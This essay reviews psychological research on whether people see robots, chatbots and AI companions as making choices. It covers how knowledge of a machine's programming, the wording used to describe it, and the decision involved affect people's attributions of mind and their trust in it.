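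Surprisingly, the honest robot scored almost as high on intentionality as the honest man. If people thought a machine that followed the rules was merely executing them, they should have rated the robot much lower. Ullman and colleagues think the question may have confused people. This is plausible, since most people don't use the word "intentionality" about board games. Some may have rated how deliberate the moves looked, and a well-made machine's moves can look as deliberate as a person's.

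### Responding like a person

Chatbots supply social behaviour more freely than any other cue. Live Science's *Human-like robot tricks people into thinking it has a mind* reports an experiment by Serena Marchesi, Agnieszka Wykowska and colleagues at the Italian Institute of Technology. People sat one at a time with iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot, and watched three two-minute clips of animals. iCub introduced itself to some of them, asked their name, made eye contact and laughed at the funny scenes, while it ignored the others and beeped.

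Before and after meeting the robot iCub, each person looked at 34 sets of pictures of it doing everyday things and chose between two descriptions of each set. For example, when iCub picked a tool from a table, the options were that it "grasped the closest object" or "was fascinated by tool use". People who had met an iCub that acted sociably were more likely to switch from mechanical descriptions to mental ones, while those who had met one that beeped stayed with the mechanical ones.

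The headline overstates the result. Participants had to choose one of two sentences, so someone who thought that iCub had picked up a tool for no particular reason might well have chosen the livelier sentence after an enjoyable few minutes with the robot. The sociable iCub also differed from the other in many ways, so the experiment can't show whether eye contact, speech or well-timed laughter made the difference. Timing could matter a good deal, because a laugh at the right moment suggests that the robot is following the film.

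Doyle and Hodges (2023) propose in *Cues trigger depiction schemas for robots, as they do for human identities* that people shift between ways of seeing a social robot, much as they shift between ways of categorising another person. If so, the question of whether someone "really" believes that iCub was fascinated may have no single answer. The same person could see the robot as a character during the film and as equipment when it needs charging.

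People may also mean less by "decides" than researchers assume. Baker, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The roles of cognitive dissonance and normative reasoning in attributions of minds*, showed 115 people a 34-second video in which a woman can't open a locked door, then finds a small robot holding a set of keys. The viewers rated 21 statements about the robot. Ratings of "makes decisions" correlated with ratings of "recognizes objects" and "can navigate new spaces", while statements such as "has free will" and "has consciousness" formed a separate group. These viewers seem to have treated making decisions as closer to a practical skill than to having an inner life, so a person could sincerely say that a machine decides things and still deny that it has a mind.

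### Whether people see a mind first

Psychologists disagree about how people get from these cues to a judgement. One side thinks that people readily see humanlike minds and then correct themselves. Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo developed this view in 2007 as the three-factor theory of anthropomorphism. The first factor is what people know about agents. They know human beings best, so they draw on that knowledge when something moves or responds like a person, and they need other knowledge, such as how machines work, to correct the impression. The second is effectance motivation, the desire to understand and predict things, which unpredictable gadgets increase. The third is the desire for company. In a 2008 study by Epley and colleagues, lonelier people were more likely to describe their pets as thoughtful or considerate. *Social Cognition Unbound* argues that these factors explain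 a significant part of why people anthropomorphise more in some cases than in others.

Clifford Nass and Youngme Moon (2000) found that people apply social norms to computers after very little interaction with them, and called this mindlessness. Someone can be polite to a computer out of habit without believing that it has feelings.

Daniel Levin and his colleagues think people often start by separating machines from agents and attribute agency to a machine only when something seems to warrant it. Baker and colleagues, who include Levin, call this selective attribution. They point out that infants distinguish living from non-living things, and that preschool children can learn that a remote-controlled robot isn't moving by itself. Adults probably have a similar distinction ready when they meet a machine.

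The two accounts predict opposite effects of thinking time. If people see a mind first, they should treat machines much like humans when they answer quickly, and the difference should grow with further thought. If people distinguish machines from humans first, the difference should be greatest in quick answers and shrink as they think longer.

Levin's group adapted a test from research on infants. A baby watches a hand reach for a bear on the right instead of a ball on the left, and then the experimenter swaps the toys. Babies expect the hand to reach for the bear in its new place, but they don't expect this of a mechanical rod. Similarly, researchers can ask adults whether a computer with a lifting arm will reach for the same object or return to the same location.

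Levin, Saylor and colleagues (2011), in *Thinking About Thinking in Computers, Robots, and People*, gave this scenario and five others like it to 33 people, each of whom made predictions about a man, a computer or a humanlike robot. They chose the goal-directed answer 59 percent of the time for the man, 45 percent for the robot and 38 percent for the computer. The difference between the man and the computer was statistically significant, but that comparison included only 21 people. Guessing between the two answers would give 50 percent, so these scenarios didn't produce a strong expectation even about the man. The researchers also described the computer in more mechanical language, which could have produced some of the difference.

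Their other experiment is more persuasive. They asked 23 students to imagine a new discovery about how a man's brain worked, then asked whether a computer would work that way too. The students said it would 64 percent of the time when the discovery was about something like how memory groups information, but only 39 percent of the time when it involved understanding minds, such as predicting what people will do from their preferences.

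*Distinguishing first-line defaults and second-line conceptualization in reasoning about humans* (Levin, Saylor and Lynn, 2010) tested the prediction about speed. People who answered quickly distinguished humans from machines more sharply than people who took their time did. This result favours the selective account most directly, but it doesn't show that slower thinking made anyone see more agency in the machine. The researchers suggest that slower thinking changed predictions about the human instead. People also set their own pace, so the slow group may have differed from the quick one in other ways. A better test would assign people at random to answer quickly or slowly.

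A 2013 experiment by Kelemen, Rottman and Seston did put people under time pressure, and its results favour the first account instead. Hurried adults tended to accept statements such as "The sun radiates heat because warmth nurtures life". Lopez-Mobilia takes this as a sign that adults retain childlike ways of thinking that they normally suppress. But the experiment supports the first account only by analogy, because seeing a purpose in the sun isn't the same as seeing a mind in a robot.

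Martini and colleagues' results fit Levin's view better. They blended pictures of a mechanical robot's face into a more humanlike robot's, and then into a real person's, in steps of 10 percent. The 160 people who rated the faces saw no more mind in the humanlike robot than in the mechanical one. Their ratings rose only once the pictures included human features, as if people had to classify a face as something that has a mind before further likeness mattered. But the researchers tested appearance, and behaviour may affect people's judgements more gradually.

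Baker and colleagues tried to find out what makes people revise their first judgement. Before showing the video of the robot with the keys, they had people write arguments for or against the existence of God, or in the second experiment sometimes about baseball, hoping to create mental conflict. People who reported more conflict during the experiment saw more mind in the robot. But arguing against God didn't create more conflict than arguing for him, so the link is only a correlation. In an earlier study by Levin's group, people who worked alongside a rather limited robot and felt more conflict saw less intention in computers. Conflict may make people reconsider without determining whether they end up seeing more mind or less. The average ratings of the robot's mind were low in both experiments, at 2.45 and 3.11 out of 7, but this doesn't settle the dispute, because people may have started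 low, or started high and corrected themselves before they reached the questionnaire.

Evidence for the first side comes largely from how people behave and what they say unprompted, while evidence for the second comes largely from what they predict when asked. Levin and colleagues themselves suggest that adults might distinguish machines from minds when they think about them, but not when they respond socially out of habit. That would explain why someone might thank a chatbot and deny a minute later that it has feelings. Varrier and Finn (2026) found that simple visual features affect how social a scene looks in ways that differ between people but are stable over time for each person, so neither account need be true of everyone.

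In 2013 experiments by Levin's group, which Baker and colleagues summarise, people became more willing to expect a robot to pursue an object after looking closely at a robot as it repeatedly chose between two objects. Neither a human shape nor simple humanlike reaching had this effect. By that standard, people see far more evidence of choice in a few minutes with an AI agent than in years of driving with anti-lock brakes.

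## Whether knowing the program removes the impression of choice

Explaining how a machine works sometimes stops people from seeing it as making decisions and sometimes has almost no effect. The result depends a good deal on which part of the behaviour is explained. Someone who has watched an AI agent compare three websites and book through one of them may still insist that it didn't choose, because somebody programmed it. People reason the same way about a washing machine, which spins when it does because an engineer arranged it, but they don't apply this reasoning consistently.

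### "Just code"

Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Sorry Now*, mainly wanted to know which apologies people like from a chatbot that has made a mistake. They also asked how much control chatbots have over their own decisions and actions, and how much responsibility for them. The average answer was 2.53 on a seven-point scale. In about 39 percent of the written explanations, people said that a chatbot is only code and can't act by itself. About 31 percent pointed to the humans who make or use chatbots, and 30 percent to a machine's lack of consciousness. (The paper analyses 162 participants, but these percentages fit a total of 195 explanations, which is how many people the researchers recruited before they excluded anyone.)

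One participant reasoned, "Chatbots are just programmed, they do not have any power or control." But the question combined control with responsibility, so some people may have meant only that a chatbot can't take the blame. The participants also rated whether chatbots can do things such as think, remember, make plans and tell right from wrong. Their average rating was 3.77, even though two-thirds of the explanations again described a machine or a program. Calling a chatbot a program evidently didn't stop people from crediting it with some of the abilities involved in making a decision.

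The word "programmed" may also mean different things to different people. One participant wrote that chatbots are limited by their programming but also "just spit out info in a mostly random pattern". This person can't have been thinking of a fixed script, as the 21 percent who chose that answer in the Searchlight poll presumably were. Some people use "programmed" to mean that someone wrote the behaviour out in advance, while others may mean little more than that the thing is made of software, which is true of every chatbot and doesn't show who decided a particular answer.

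### What children and adults expect of a programmed robot

Adults are more likely than young children to think a robot has less freedom to choose than a human. In *Constrained Choice* (2021), the psychologists Teresa Flanagan, Joshua Rottman and Lauren Howard compared what adults and children aged five to seven thought about a humanoid robot and a human child. In morally neutral stories, the children credited the robot and the human with similar freedom to choose, while the adults credited the human with more. When the stories involved a moral issue, both age groups thought the robot's actions were more constrained than the human's.

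*Children's Developing Beliefs About Agency and Free Will* (Flanagan and Kushnir, 2022) describes stories about a robot that always played science games because its makers had programmed it to, and a boy who always played them because he liked them. Children and adults alike expected both characters to choose a science game over a history game. When the science game was broken, the children expected the robot to play something else, but the adults didn't. In another story, a playmate would cry if the science game was brought out. Adults expected the boy to switch games but not the robot, while the children split evenly over whether the robot would switch.

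The adults' answer about the broken game is odd to anyone who knows about programming. A programmer can easily add an instruction to play another game if the first one doesn't work, and most real machines contain many instructions of that kind. The adults seem to have taken "programmed to play science games" to mean "programmed to do nothing else". They had also been told that the robot had never played anything else, which encouraged this reading. In the story, the boy played science games because he liked them and the robot played them because it was programmed to, so the experiment changed the kind of agent and the reason for the action at the same time. A story about a boy whose parents make him play science games would help to separate the two.

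It is also somewhat unclear what the children meant. *Do Children Ascribe the Ability to Choose to Humanoid Robots?*, by Flanagan, Rottman and Howard, reports an earlier version with 32 children, who said whether the robot or the boy "chose to" play a game or "had to". When nothing stood in the way, their answers didn't differ reliably from guessing for either character. So in that study, at least, the similar ratings might show only that the question was hard. When the science game was broken, most of the children expected both characters to play the other game and then said that they "had to". A child can apparently expect a machine to adapt to a problem without thinking it has any choice.

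In a later study that Flanagan and Kushnir describe, researchers told children aged 4 to 11 about a Roomba vacuum cleaner, Amazon's Alexa and a humanoid robot called Nao. They asked, for example, whether a Roomba programmed to clean the bedroom could choose to clean the kitchen instead. Children under eight were more likely than older ones to say that the machines could go against their programming. The older children were more likely to say that a machine had no choice when its ordinary behaviour hurt someone. Flanagan and Kushnir suggest that children gradually learn to see programming as a constraint, but say they know of no research on what children think programming is, which leaves a large gap in the explanation.

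### Bypassing

Philosophers discuss a similar inference in debates about free will. Determinism is the thesis that earlier events and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens, including what people do. Many people who read or hear a description of a deterministic world say that nobody in it acts freely. *Determinism and attributions of consciousness*, a study of how people judge humanlike machines, cites evidence that such descriptions also affect whether people see someone as deciding and deliberating.

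Murray and Nahmias (2012), in *Explaining Away Incompatibilist Intuitions*, think many of these answers rest on a confusion they call bypassing, the belief that a mechanism makes a system's reasoning irrelevant to what it does. Someone who makes this mistake about a woman considering a job offer would say that, in a deterministic world, she would have taken the job whatever she thought of the salary.

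Many people do seem to believe something like this. According to a 2025 post on The Experimental Philosophy Blog, when researchers ask whether people's actions in a deterministic universe depend on their beliefs and values, participants say no, and many later studies have repeated the result. Critics reply that participants may accept that the woman's view of the salary affects what she does, but think that it can't count for much if earlier events fixed her view too.

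*A Naturalistic Vision of Free Will* reports a result that fits the bypassing account fairly well. The researchers gave participants a detailed description of a brain-imaging technology that could record what a person was thinking and deciding. About four in five participants said that the existence of this technology wouldn't rule out free will or responsibility. Perhaps they pictured a machine that recorded people's thinking while that thinking still led to their decisions.

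Determinism doesn't imply that a person's reasoning is bypassed, because a chain of causes can run through that reasoning. The same is true of programming. One way to check is to change an intermediate step and see whether the result changes. Suppose a chess program rejects a capture because it calculates that it would lose a rook. If an engineer alters that calculation so that the rook looks safe, the program may well take the piece. Its assessment of the position affects the move, even though every step follows the program. Anthropic's researchers did something similar when they suppressed a language model's internal pattern for "rabbit", and the model ended the line with a different rhyme.

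But anti-lock brakes pass this test too. If an engineer changes the slip calculation, the valve moves at a different moment, but it still isn't making a decision, because the engineers settled almost everything in advance. The test is enough to reject a bad argument against machine choice, but passing it doesn't show that a machine chooses.

The argument "it was programmed, so it didn't choose" works when a developer wrote a particular response in advance, to appear whenever a user types certain words. In that case the developer decided what the machine would say, and the machine only delivered it. The argument doesn't extend to all software, because programs differ in how much their developers worked out beforehand.

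### Identical behaviour, different programs

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in a huge table. The table covers all the likely ways the first few minutes could go, so the machine would behave just like one that worked out its replies. In *People Evaluate Agents Based on the Algorithms That Drive Their Behavior*, Bigelow and Ullman (2025) based an experiment on this idea to test whether people judge a machine by its behaviour alone or also by the program behind it.

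They recruited 598 people for two main experiments and taught them a small programming language made of blocks such as "move forward", "turn left", "if path to right" and "repeat". About 60 percent had never programmed. Participants then watched pairs of videos in which two programs steered a robot through the same maze, with each block lighting up as it ran, and picked the better program. The researchers compared the programs on three measures:

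ActionEfficiency(p, m) = −|Run(p, m)|

RepresentationEfficiency(p) = −|p|

Generalization(p) = (1 ÷ |M|) × Σ Solves(p, m), summed over every maze m in M

p is a program, m is a maze and M is a large set of mazes. Run(p, m) is the list of actions the program takes in the maze, and the bars mean "count the items". The first formula therefore favours programs that take fewer actions, and the second favours programs with fewer blocks. Solves(p, m) is 1 if the robot reaches the goal and 0 if it doesn't, so the third measure is the share of the mazes in M that the program can solve.

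For example, two programs might each steer a robot down a straight corridor to a goal five squares ahead. Program A turns right and carries on wherever it finds a path to the right. Program B turns right twice there, which leaves the robot facing back the way it came. This corridor has no side paths, so both programs make the same five moves and five checks for a path, and each scores −10 on action efficiency. If both have six blocks, each scores −6 on representation efficiency. But over 1,000 random mazes, program A might reach the goal in 300 and program B in only 3, which gives generalization scores of 0.3 and 0.003. A viewer can see this difference only by reading the blocks.

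In each pair that Bigelow and Ullman analysed, the programs differed clearly on one measure and were equal or nearly equal on the other two. The second experiment used more pairs and asked half the participants which program would solve more mazes. The table gives the share of choices that went to the faster, shorter or more general program.

| Difference between the programs | "Better", first experiment | "Better", second experiment | "Solves more mazes", second experiment |
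|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actions | 96% | 88% | 60% |
| Number of blocks | 89% | 66% | 44% |
| Share of mazes solved | 62% | 62% | 63% |

The preference for the more general program is modest, since guessing would give 50 percent. But the robots behaved identically in those pairs, so the preference must have come from the code. Bigelow and Ullman note that people chose the more general program equally often under both questions, and conclude that those who picked the "better" program were already estimating how many mazes it could solve. However, the pairs in which people most often called the general program better weren't reliably the ones in which they most often thought it would solve more mazes, which doesn't fit that conclusion well. The researchers hadn't expected this, and suggest that people may estimate something slightly different, such as whether a program can handle complicated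 mazes.

The experiment also directed people's attention to the code, because most of the training was about it. In a further study, Bigelow and Ullman asked 300 people about "agents" instead of "programs", and the preferences based on code didn't change significantly. This makes it less likely that the word "program" produced the result, but it doesn't show that people would think about a machine's program if nobody showed it to them.

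Participants weren't asked whether a robot decided anything, and you can think one calculator is better than another without thinking that either makes choices. But knowing that the robots ran programs didn't stop people from distinguishing between them. They preferred a program that could handle situations other than the one in front of it, and that flexibility is part of what people look for in a decision. Bigelow and Ullman, following Block, would assign credit in a similar way. They would credit a machine's clever remark to whoever filled in the table it came from, but could credit the machine if the remark came from general methods of learning and planning. Showing people the same pairs of robots and asking which one decided on its route would test whether people agree.

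### People who built their own AI companions

Bigelow and Ullman's participants spent less than a minute with each program. Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026), in *A Life of Its Own*, studied people who had lived for months with AI companions, which are language models that people treat as friends or partners. These people had partly built their companions themselves, adding features such as long-term memory, tools or a timer that starts the model when nobody is talking to it.

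Feng and colleagues first examined twelve open-source software projects. Four were complete companion systems, four were assistants for practical tasks, one served both purposes, and three were components for use in other systems. The researchers read the code and the prompts (the written instructions to the models) without running the software, so their findings are about what the developers set up, not what the systems did.

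Companions and assistants have much the same mechanism. Code gives the model a chance to act, usually on a timer, and the model then chooses what to do. In the companion system pulse, a timer starts the model while the user is away and lets it explore, create, get in touch or rest. Even if the model chooses rest, the software saves a short note about the episode and feeds it into later sessions, so the companion might tell its user about its quiet afternoon. The assistant Sentient could use the same afternoon to remove duplicates and resolve contradictions in what it has stored about the user.

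The projects also differed in what prompts a message. GAIA, an assistant, acts on its own only for reminders and tasks that it is tracking. Miru, a companion, treats a long silence as a reason to say hello. Miru also stores its model's impressions of the user, which may be wrong, whereas GAIA instructs its model to rely on what the user has said.

Bypassing does happen in some of this software. Sentient's code holds back notifications during the user's quiet hours, whatever the model proposed. In GAIA, if a background run starts by mistake, only a written instruction tells the model to stop without notifying the user, and the model could fail to follow it. The dylan-heartbeat component sends a message by default unless the model explicitly signals that it should do nothing. A user whose phone stays quiet can't tell whether a rule blocked the message, as could happen in Sentient, or the model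 signaled that none should be sent, as dylan-heartbeat requires.

The researchers then interviewed ten people who had built or modified a companion. One of them, P10, had once mentioned in passing that she regretted not attending a certain school. Later, after a scheduled wake-up, her companion searched the school's website without being asked. She was very moved. The interviewers asked whether it would change her feelings to know that a program or preset rule had triggered this. She said it wouldn't, explaining that the wake-up "was programmed" but how her companion used it was "something he decided at that moment".

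P10 had set when the companion would act but not its goal or how it would pursue it, and she saw choice in the parts she had left open. Feng and colleagues conclude that people generally experience autonomy where the configuration leaves a decision to the model. They connect this to Dennett's intentional stance, since P10 could explain the timer by its design and still make sense of the search by attributing wants to the companion.

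P10 is the only quoted participant who traces the impression of choice to a particular gap in the program. P1 and P2 understood the program and kept the impression, but described it more loosely. P1 knew that AI has no consciousness, yet said that her companion felt more like a being with a soul. P2 valued the companion's independent personality while accepting that it might be simulated.

The impression also affected what people built. P9 had come to see her companion as a partner, so she gave it a file for recording wishes, including ones it couldn't fulfil. P10 went to great trouble to connect an email account so her companion could write to pen pals without her reading the letters. It used the account only a few times, but she didn't regret the effort. P3 cut a large part of her written instructions after her companion complained that they were too controlling.

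They still treated the software as something they could control. P6 let her companion order takeaway food but required it to ask before paying. When P1's companion changed files on her computer and broke its own messaging connection, she took away its permission to edit anything. P6 felt hurt when her companion forgot things about her, even though she attributed the lapses to engineering faults. She then discussed with it how to prevent such faults.

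The researchers recruited all ten participants, women aged 19 to 37, through one social media platform. Nine described their companions as romantic partners. Anyone who lost the feeling of a relationship when she set up the timer would probably have given up the project, and so would never have joined the study. The interviews therefore show that the impression of choice can survive knowledge of the program, but not how often it does.

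The participants' knowledge also had limits. P10 knew why her companion woke up, because she had scheduled it, but she didn't know why it looked up the school. The software may have given the model her old remark and a list of things it could do. If she had seen that text, she might have felt differently about the search, or she might have thought that picking out that one remark was what made it a choice. We can't tell from the study, because its participants mostly understood the arrangements around the choice.

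Still, the interviews give reason to doubt that a simple notice would correct people's impressions. Feng and colleagues observe that California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, focuses largely on making sure users know they are talking to an AI, but all ten participants already knew this.

### How much depends on the description

People who haven't built a machine depend on what others tell them about it, and the wording can affect their judgements. Research that Flanagan and Kushnir review found that adults generally don't credit a robot with free will when a story describes it as calculating, processing or pre-programmed, but are more willing to when the story gives it experiences and mental abilities. This is partly unsurprising, since the stories differed in what the robot was like as well as in their wording.

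Langer and colleagues (2022) came closer to isolating the effect of wording. They described the same kind of decision-making system to different people as an algorithm, a computer program or artificial intelligence, among other terms. The label affected how complex people thought the system was and how they evaluated it. Complexity isn't the same as choice, but the result is a reason to be careful when comparing studies that use different terms. People might say "just code" less often when asked about "artificial intelligence" than when asked about "computer programs", even if the software were identical.

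Telling people that a person controls a robot can also lead them to describe it in more human terms. In an experiment reported in *Anthropomorphism of Robots*, participants watched a video of a robot after hearing either that it could act on its own or that someone in another room was controlling it. They were more likely to describe the remote-controlled robot with words such as "friendly" or "rude", although the researchers had expected them to see the independent one as more human. Perhaps they were describing the person at the controls. The children in Lopez-Mobilia's experiment showed the opposite pattern, but they could see the adult with the controller, and they had to say whether the robot itself could think.

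Explaining how a robot reaches its decisions may do little to remove the impression of choice either. *Does the Correspondence Bias Apply to Social Robots?* cites a study in which people received clear information about how a robot makes decisions and still attributed the results to the robot's thinking. If the researchers used the phrase "makes decisions" with their participants, this is hardly surprising, because the phrase assumes that the robot decides.

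## Trust in machines that follow rules and machines that judge

People who see a machine as making decisions might trust it more because it seems able to deal with surprises, or less because they don't want a machine to have the final say. Psychologists have found both effects, partly because they use "trust" to mean different things. Trust in competence is the belief that a machine will do its job well. Trust in motives is the belief that the machine, or the company behind it, isn't working against the user. Reliance is what the person does, such as taking the advice or letting the car steer. A driver can think a navigation app is excellent at finding routes, suspect that it sends people past its advertisers' shops, and follow its directions anyway.

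### Decisions people don't want a machine to make

*People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reports nine studies of people in the United States and Canada. In most of them, participants read about a human or a machine making a decision with someone's life or freedom at stake, then rated from 1 to 5 how acceptable it was for that human or machine to decide. In the surgery stories, for example, either a doctor or a computer called HealthComp chose to operate on a boy who had been hit by a car. The operation could save him from permanent paralysis but had a 5 percent chance of killing him, and nobody could reach his parents.

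| Decision | Outcome in the story | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | None given | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Parole | None given | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Risky surgery | The boy died | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| Drone strike on a terrorist | It missed him and killed four children | 2.97 | 1.69 |
| Risky surgery | The boy recovered | 3.43 | 2.71 |

People preferred the doctor even when the operation worked. Bigman and Gray take this as evidence that the aversion doesn't depend on expecting machines to decide badly. But participants could have put one good result down to luck and still doubted the machine's competence. The parole study also gave the humans an advantage, because it described them as legal and mental health experts and community representatives, and the computer as a general-purpose machine that government agencies used for calculations and decisions. Since every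 story involved a moral decision, the studies can't show whether people object less to machines making other kinds of decisions.

Participants also rated the mind of the human or machine, using the two dimensions of agency and experience. They gave the parole computer 2.73 out of 5 for agency and only 1.20 for experience. Bigman and Gray then estimated how much of the gap in acceptability these ratings could account for. A capacity accounts for a large part of the gap if people rate the machine much lower on it and if people who give lower ratings also find the decision less acceptable. For parole, with figures rounded, the gap divides as follows:

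gap in acceptability = part linked to agency + part linked to experience + remainder

1.60 = 0.78 + 0.18 + 0.64

For the failed drone strike, the result was quite different:

1.28 = 0.20 + 0.86 + 0.22

Perceived mind accounts for more than half of the gap in both cases, but mostly through agency in one and experience in the other. Part of the reason may be that the drone story described the computer as "totally lacking in emotional compassion". When Bigman and Gray repeated the study without that description, the two contributions were more even, at 0.42 for agency and 0.54 for experience. In the successful surgery, only agency made a significant contribution. It is hard to conclude from these results that people object mainly to either a machine's lack of feeling or its lack of thought.

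People were more willing to involve a machine when it advised a doctor than when it decided alone. When 100 people could choose who should decide about the surgery, 64 chose the doctor with advice from HealthComp, 32 the doctor alone and 4 HealthComp alone. Evidence of the machine's skill also helped, at least when people compared it directly with the doctor. When both had a success rate of 75 percent, 7 percent of people chose HealthComp over the doctor, but 72 percent did when HealthComp's rate was 95 percent.

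This second effect disappeared when each person rated only the doctor or only HealthComp. A higher success rate then made no significant difference to how acceptable either was, even though everyone had read that doctors average 75 percent. Perhaps people pay more attention to a number when they have to choose between two options. Rating one option is also a different task from choosing between two, since someone can prefer a more successful computer to an ordinary doctor and still feel that no computer should decide.

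### A car called Iris

An earlier experiment seems to point the other way. For *The Mind in the Machine* (2014), Waytz, Heafner and Epley put 100 people in a driving simulator. Some drove an ordinary car, while others had a car that could control its own steering and speed. An experimenter told one group with the self-driving car about its features and what was about to happen. Another group heard much the same information from recordings of a woman's voice, and their car was named Iris.

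Participants rated the car after the first six-minute course. On the second course, another vehicle pulled out and hit them in a crash designed to be unavoidable. The researchers measured how much each person's heart rate rose, and students later watched videos of the participants and judged how startled each one looked. The researchers treated a calmer reaction as a sign of trust.

People trusted Iris more than the same car without a name or voice, by about half a standard deviation on a measure that combined the questionnaire with these physical reactions. The difference came mainly from the physical reactions. Questionnaire scores were also higher for Iris, but not significantly (p = .14).

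Staying calm in a crash is a strange measure of trust, though. Someone who fully trusted a car might be more shocked when it crashed, and a familiar recorded voice could relax people whatever they thought of the driving. A better sign of reliance is how long people looked away from the road, which was less than 3 percent of the time in both self-driving cars. (General Motors helped to fund the research.)

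Waytz and colleagues attribute the greater trust to the humanlike mind that people saw in Iris. But they measured this by asking how smart the car was and how well it could sense its surroundings, anticipate events and plan a route. A self-driving car needs all of these abilities to drive well, so people may simply have trusted the car more because it seemed better at driving.

These findings are compatible with Bigman and Gray's. Waytz and colleagues compared one machine with another, whereas Bigman and Gray compared machines with people, so a voice could make a machine more trusted but still much less trusted than a doctor. The machines also had different amounts of discretion. Everyone in the simulator wanted the car to follow the road without crashing, and a car that can plan ahead is better at that. HealthComp had to weigh the risk of death against a life of paralysis, and intelligence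 doesn't determine how much each should count. A passenger could therefore trust Iris to steer and still object to a program deciding whom to hit.

Bigman and Gray also gave their machine a voice. In one recording, HealthComp spoke expressively and claimed to have emotions, while in the other it spoke flatly and said it had none. The expressive voice raised ratings of experience from 1.14 to 1.95, but the rise in acceptability, from 2.29 to 2.43, was not significant. Bigman and Gray suggest that an emotional machine may unsettle people and cancel out the benefit. Most listeners may also not have believed that HealthComp had emotions, since 1.95 out of 5 is still low.

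### The fear of being treated as a standard case

Some people object to a machine because they think it will follow a rule too closely. A rule treats two patients alike if they match on the facts it uses, but a patient may worry that it leaves out the fact that matters. Chiara Longoni, Andrea Bonezzi and Carey Morewedge call this worry "uniqueness neglect". According to NYU Stern's summary of their research, people see medical care from AI as standardised.

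*Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision* (Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, 2020) reviews experiments that the three researchers had published a year earlier. People were less likely to use care from an AI provider than from a comparable human one, and would pay more to switch from the AI to the human than the other way. The reluctance disappeared when the AI provider tailored its care to the patient, or when a human oversaw its decisions. So people seem to have objected more to a fixed procedure that nobody would adjust for them than to the machine itself.

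The reluctance also disappeared when people considered someone else's care. This suggests that uniqueness neglect can't explain all of Bigman and Gray's results, because their participants still preferred the doctor when judging the treatment of a stranger's child. People may object to AI in medicine both because it could overlook something about them and because they don't think a machine should make treatment decisions for anyone.

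The strength of this reluctance is easy to exaggerate. In one experiment, participants chose among providers that differed in accuracy, price and whether they were human or automated. On average, the type of provider mattered most, accuracy slightly less and price much less. Opinions varied so widely that a fair number of people probably preferred the automated provider. Two critics, Pezzo and Beckstead, argued that people favoured the AI when it performed better. Longoni and colleagues replied that they had never claimed otherwise, since people weigh their dislike of an automated provider against its other qualities.

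*Uniqueness neglect on consumer resistance to AI*, a later set of four studies, also links this fear to resistance and suggests that a loss of trust connects the two. In *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge argue that people avoid medical AI partly because they find algorithms hard to understand and wrongly believe they understand how doctors decide. This explanation doesn't depend on people feeling unique. A patient might refuse an algorithm because they can't see how it reaches its answer, without noticing that the doctor's reasoning is mostly hidden too.

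People may also trust a system when it finds a problem and doubt the same system when it doesn't. The American Marketing Association's *Patients Trust AI More When the News Is Bad* describes five studies in which people were less willing to follow an AI system's advice when the advice was that they didn't need medical care. This could be ordinary caution, since false reassurance could be fatal, while a false alarm may lead only to an unnecessary appointment.

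### Tasks that seem to need a rule

Outside medicine, people's willingness to use an algorithm depends partly on whether they think the task is objective, meaning that it involves measurable facts. Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019), in *Let the Machine Decide*, compared clicks on adverts for advice from a human or an algorithm. For dating advice, 2.1 percent clicked on the human version and 0.5 percent on the algorithmic one. For financial advice, the figures were 1.8 and 1.6 percent. People may also click out of curiosity, so these figures don't show that anyone would have taken the advice.

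People also clicked more on an advert for algorithmic dating advice when it claimed that data is the best way to choose whom to date, according to *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, a Boston University page about the same research. The advert changed what people thought dating requires, without giving them any reason to think that the algorithm understood love.

A fixed rule can appeal to people because a decider who is free to consider anything about a person can also consider their accent or surname. In a 2018 experiment on decisions at work, Min Kyung Lee found that people thought an algorithm was as fair as a human manager at assigning and scheduling work, and attributed its fairness to efficiency and objectivity. They thought it was less fair than a manager at hiring and evaluating workers because it lacked intuition and judgement. Objectivity helped the algorithm match the manager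 on some tasks, but it didn't make people prefer the algorithm.

Patients might prefer an algorithm when their condition is embarrassing. Longoni and colleagues think many people would choose one to test for a sexually transmitted disease, although they present this as a question for future research. If they are right, a machine's lack of feeling could be an advantage, because people don't want their clinic to judge them.

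People can want both individual attention and equal treatment. In each case, they care about which facts a decision takes into account. A patient who wants a doctor to consider an unusual symptom may well, when applying for a job, want the employer to ignore everything except the work.

### Reliance on chatbots

Most of these experiments predate ChatGPT's public release, so participants usually had to imagine the machine or judge it from a short description. Newer studies use systems people already know and measure reliance more directly.

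For *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (2025), Colombatto, Birch and Fleming asked 410 American adults general knowledge questions, such as whether Colombia or Germany has more people. After answering, participants saw what they believed was ChatGPT's answer and could change their own. The advice came from earlier participants and was right about 62 percent of the time, almost exactly as often as the people receiving it. When the two answers differed, people switched 58 percent of the time, but this didn't significantly improve their accuracy.

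Participants also rated ChatGPT on 20 mental capacities, which fell into two groups, intelligence and experience. People who saw more intelligence in ChatGPT took more of its advice, switching in roughly 3 percent more of the disagreements for each extra 10 points of intelligence on a 100-point scale. People who saw more experience, such as happiness or fear, took slightly less advice. The intelligence group included "choosing", "deciding" and "planning", so people who see ChatGPT as a decider may well rely on it more. But the group also included memory and knowledge, which are more obviously useful for questions about populations.

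What people said about trust sometimes differed from what they did. Those who thought ChatGPT was more conscious also said they trusted its advice more in general (a correlation of 0.25), but they didn't take more of it and, if anything, took slightly less (−0.10). People who received more accurate advice didn't accept it more often either, which isn't very surprising because nobody told them which answers were correct.

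Making a chatbot seem more human doesn't reliably make people trust it either. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes on Engagement*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) had 2,400 people in six countries chat for a few minutes with versions of a GPT-4o chatbot. The most humanlike version had a name, varied its response speed, used emojis and asked friendly follow-up questions, while the least humanlike was neutral and factual.

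People found the friendlier chatbot more human, by about 0.39 points on a five-point scale, and sent it more messages. But they didn't think it was more competent or intelligent. They then decided how many of 100 points to entrust to the chatbot in a game with real rewards. The average was almost identical for the two versions, and the sample was large enough to rule out all but a small difference.

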